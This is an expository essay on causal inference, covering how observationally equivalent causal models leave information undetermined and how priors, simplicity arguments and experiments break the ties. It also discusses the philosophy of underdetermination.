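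If all these graphs are equally likely at the start, a learner with any amount of observational data has at most a 1 in 2^2,500 chance of correctly predicting the effects of all the interventions, the same as from guessing. Fifty experiments, one on each variable in the upper layer, are enough to identify the correct graph, and in the worst case at least fifty are needed.

Emadi also proves that the missing information can't grow faster than n² if every equation and noise distribution comes from a fixed, finite list. Without such a list there is no limit. In the 80% example, writing down the unknown probability q alone takes more bits with each additional decimal place.

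Experiments can also leave a gap in what we know about the causal model. The two models of the patient's death differ by one bit, because the drug never matters in one and always matters in the other. Emadi places m such pairs side by side, which leaves m bits undetermined even after every possible experiment. In a more complex family, where each outcome can depend on many of the treatments, this gap also grows as n².

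Assumptions shrink the gap between observation and intervention by very different amounts.

| Assumption | Bits still missing |
|---|---|
| The graph is known, there are no hidden common causes, and every combination of values sometimes occurs | A constant, however many variables there are |
| The graph is unknown but faithful, there are no hidden common causes, and every combination sometimes occurs | At most about log₂(n!), which is 25 bits for 11 variables |
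| The graph is known but contains hidden common causes | n/2 in Emadi's example |

Faithfulness excludes the families of equal variables, because their exact copying creates independences that don't follow from the graphs. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about the directions of arrows. In the T-cell network, independences alone would leave 336 possible graphs, or 8.4 bits of uncertainty.

These figures come from deliberately difficult constructions, so they don't show how much information is missing in a typical study. The number of bits also doesn't measure importance, since a single bit would settle the question Fisher's opponents were asking, whether smoking causes lung cancer.

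### Prior odds of 3 to 1 stay 3 to 1

A Bayesian statistician could give each rival model a prior probability and update it with the data. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two models after seeing the data equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under one model divided by its probability under the other.

Suppose the prior odds are 3 to 1 that X causes Y rather than the reverse, and we observe 1,000 cases in the proportions of the 80% table. X and Y agree in 800 cases and differ in 200, so the data have probability 0.4^800 × 0.1^200 under both models. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 3 to 1, as they would even after a billion cases. The Bayesian's estimate of P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) also stays at 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.725.

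Even a small experiment would change the odds. If someone sets X = 1 for 25 cases and Y = 1 for 20 of them, the likelihood ratio is about 124, and the odds rise to roughly 370 to 1.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) shows that if two models fit the data equally well but disagree about some share of the possible interventions, any learner using that data will, on average, be wrong about at least half of that share under one of the two models. The researchers also trained image classifiers on pictures of three digits in which ink colour was correlated with the size of the number. The classifiers made no errors on new pictures of the same kind, but when the researchers edited a single digit, the classifiers' answers disagreed with labels based on shape 26% of the time.

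### When the prior breaks the tie

The argument is more complicated if a hypothesis is a graph with unknown probabilities. A Bayesian then averages the likelihood over all their possible values, and this average, called the marginal likelihood, can differ between two graphs that fit the data equally well.

Take the 1,000 patients again and compare "treatment affects survival" with "survival affects treatment", ignoring hidden causes. (Time order excludes the second graph, but the counts don't include it.) In each graph, let every unknown probability be equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1. The ratio of the marginal likelihoods is then

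(died + 1)(survived + 1) / ((untreated + 1)(treated + 1)) = (559 × 443) / (711 × 291) ≈ 1.2.

A ratio of 1.2 turns prior odds of 3 to 1 into 3.6 to 1. The ratio would still be 1.2 with a million patients, so more data would not strengthen the conclusion. The preference comes entirely from the choice of prior. If the statistician instead treats every possible set of probabilities for the table's four cells as equally likely, the ratio is exactly 1.

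Many Bayesian methods deliberately use priors that give all graphs in a Markov equivalence class the same marginal likelihood. *Overcoming Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inference of Molecular Signalling Networks* (2026) relies on a 2002 theorem by Dan Geiger and David Heckerman that gives a condition under which this holds. According to *How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?* (2026), only two Bayesian scores have this property, one for categorical data and one for linear models with normal noise. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) warns that giving each graph's parameters the same prior distribution does not guarantee equal marginal likelihoods, and the drug example illustrates why.

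Other researchers use the prior to choose between the two causal directions. *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* (Dhir, Power and van der Wilk, 2023) assumes that the distribution of the cause carries no information about the mechanism that produces the effect. It builds a prior for each direction from this assumption and compares their marginal likelihoods, which can differ even if both directions could fit any data. On 100 simulated data sets drawn from the paper's own priors, the estimated error rate was about zero. On the Tübingen pairs, the method scored 78.3 on a scale where guessing gives 50 and a perfect ranking gives 100. That was slightly better than the nine alternatives tested, but the drop from the simulated results suggests that many real pairs don't look like draws from the prior.

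*Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding of Two Discrete Variables* (2016) reports the same limit for its Bayesian method. Even infinitely many samples of two variables can only make some causal structures more likely than others.

### Simplicity and independent mechanisms

The most ambitious attempt to justify such a preference uses description length. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, propose that if X causes Y, the shortest description of their joint distribution consists of separate descriptions of P(X) and P(Y | X). Neither description should contain information that would shorten the other. They call this condition algorithmic independence.

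For example, let X be −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y be normally distributed with variance 1 around a mean of 2X. If X causes Y, the mechanism is easy to describe, since X shifts a bell curve. If Y causes X, then Y starts out with a two-humped distribution for no apparent reason, and the mechanism is an S-shaped curve:

P(X=1 | y) = ½(1 + tanh 2y).

The curve must have its centre exactly halfway between the humps, and its slope must match their distance and width. A small change to the curve alone would make the distribution of Y given X non-normal. Nothing in the reversed model explains why the two parts fit together so well, so Janzing and Schölkopf reject it. If each model's parts depend on each other, they reject both models and suspect a hidden common cause or some other complication.

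They also point out that this can be read as a Bayesian prior in which each additional bit of description halves a model's probability. A model that needs 20 more bits than its rival would start at odds of about a million to one against, without any likelihood ratio from the data.

The idea has several weaknesses. As *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* (2017) explains, no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so practical methods such as SLOPE use other measures of description length. Janzing and Schölkopf themselves are uneasy about the complexity of "the true distribution", because a coin that lands heads with probability 1/π would count as simple, while a coin whose probability is an arbitrary string of decimals would count as extremely complex. They suggest describing probabilities only to a limited precision, but then a table of four numbers has hardly any complexity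 left to compare. In the symmetrical 80% table, the two directions have descriptions of the same length.

*Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) notes that the algorithmic Markov condition, much like the statistical one, identifies only the equivalence class. Choosing a direction requires the further postulate of independent mechanisms.

That postulate can be false. *On causally asymmetric versions of Occam's Razor and their relation to thermodynamics* (Janzing, 2008) raises the objection that an engineer can build a device with any loop-free causal graph that fits a given distribution, by making each part a random generator whose inputs are its direct causes. An engineer could therefore build the reversed model above, with a two-humped Y and a carefully adjusted S-curve, and the rule would get the direction wrong. Janzing defends the rule on the grounds that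 such adjustments seldom occur in nature. In physical systems, noise tends to come from surroundings that start out unrelated to the system, which is also why heat flows from hot to cold. This is a reasonable defence of the preference, but it rests on physics and doesn't support a general belief that simpler theories are truer.

### No causes in, no causes out

Bareinboim and colleagues see their theorem as the formal basis for a slogan that the philosopher Nancy Cartwright used in 1989, "no causes in, no causes out", meaning that causal conclusions need causal premises. A premise about the observational distribution alone is true of every model that produces that distribution, so it can't exclude any of them.

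The premises that do exclude rival models are about mechanisms, even if they sound statistical. Because of Darmois's construction, assuming that the noise is independent of X excludes rivals only when combined with an assumption about how the noise enters the equation. Experiments also need a causal premise, that the coin toss changed who got the treatment and didn't affect the outcome in any other way.

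Philosophers of science discuss a broader problem, the underdetermination of theories by evidence. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment tests a group of hypotheses together, so a failed prediction doesn't show which of them is wrong. W. V. Quine later argued that incompatible theories could each fit all possible observations. Newton's mechanics is a standard example, since it makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant velocity.

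*Causal Humility* (2026) distinguishes this problem from ordinary statistical uncertainty and applies it to fairness. If the evidence fits several causal accounts of a disparity, an institution that relies on one of them to decide whether there was discrimination may be giving that account more authority than it deserves.

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin gave two of the best-known replies in 1991. In one, they argued that theories are equivalent only relative to the observations that current instruments and background knowledge make possible, so theories that are equivalent now may not remain so. This is a good reply for interventions, because rival causal models, unlike the two versions of Newton's mechanics, predict different results for an experiment that somebody may one day be able to run. It doesn't help the family of the patient who died, because no future experiment can treat that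 patient both ways.

Their other reply was that a hypothesis can gain support, through a wider theory, from evidence it doesn't itself predict. For example, the physics of gases supports the claim that altitude affects temperature, as do measurements from weather stations. Much of the background knowledge used in causal inference works this way, but the wider theory usually rests on its own experiments, so the causal premises ultimately come from those experiments.

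Critics also object that philosophers invent most of the rival models, but this objection removes only some of them. Although a hidden variable that stores every patient's record is certainly an invention, Fisher's gene and the different supply and demand curves that fitted the same prices were not.

### How the ties were broken

The cases differ most in how well anyone can check the assumption or evidence that decided between the rivals.

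| Case | Rivals that fit the same data | What decides between them | How far that can be tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correlated quantities | X causes Y, Y causes X, or a hidden cause affects both | Restrictions on the noise and the shape of the relation | Data can refute the restrictions; on pairs with a known direction, the best methods are right about three times in four |
| Market prices | Any two different slopes for supply and demand | An instrument that moves only one curve | Its strength is measurable; its exclusion assumption is hardly testable unless there is a second instrument |
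| Smoking | Cigarettes or a gene causes the cancer | Cornfield's inequality, twins, and the speed at which the disease spread | Well, because each could have supported the gene |
| Signalling proteins | 336 graphs with the same 17 links | Experiments on individual molecules | Well for strong effects, by further experiments; less well if there are hidden causes |
| Images | The true factors or mixtures of them | Labels, changes over time, or interventions on the factors | Directly only where the true factors are known, as in simulations |
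| One patient's death | The drug killed the patient or made no difference | An assumption such as "the drug never harms anyone" | Sometimes refutable, but no experiment can confirm it |
| Language models | Texts from honest trials or from biased and invented ones | Trust in the people who ran and reported the trials | By repeating the trials |

A researcher who relies on an assumption instead of an experiment has to check it with evidence from outside the observational data, and that evidence isn't always available.

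The amount of mathematics behind a tie-breaker is a poor guide to how much to trust it. LiNGAM's theorem is much stronger than Cornfield's inequality, but it was little help with the Tübingen pairs, while the inequality gave other people a specific claim to investigate.
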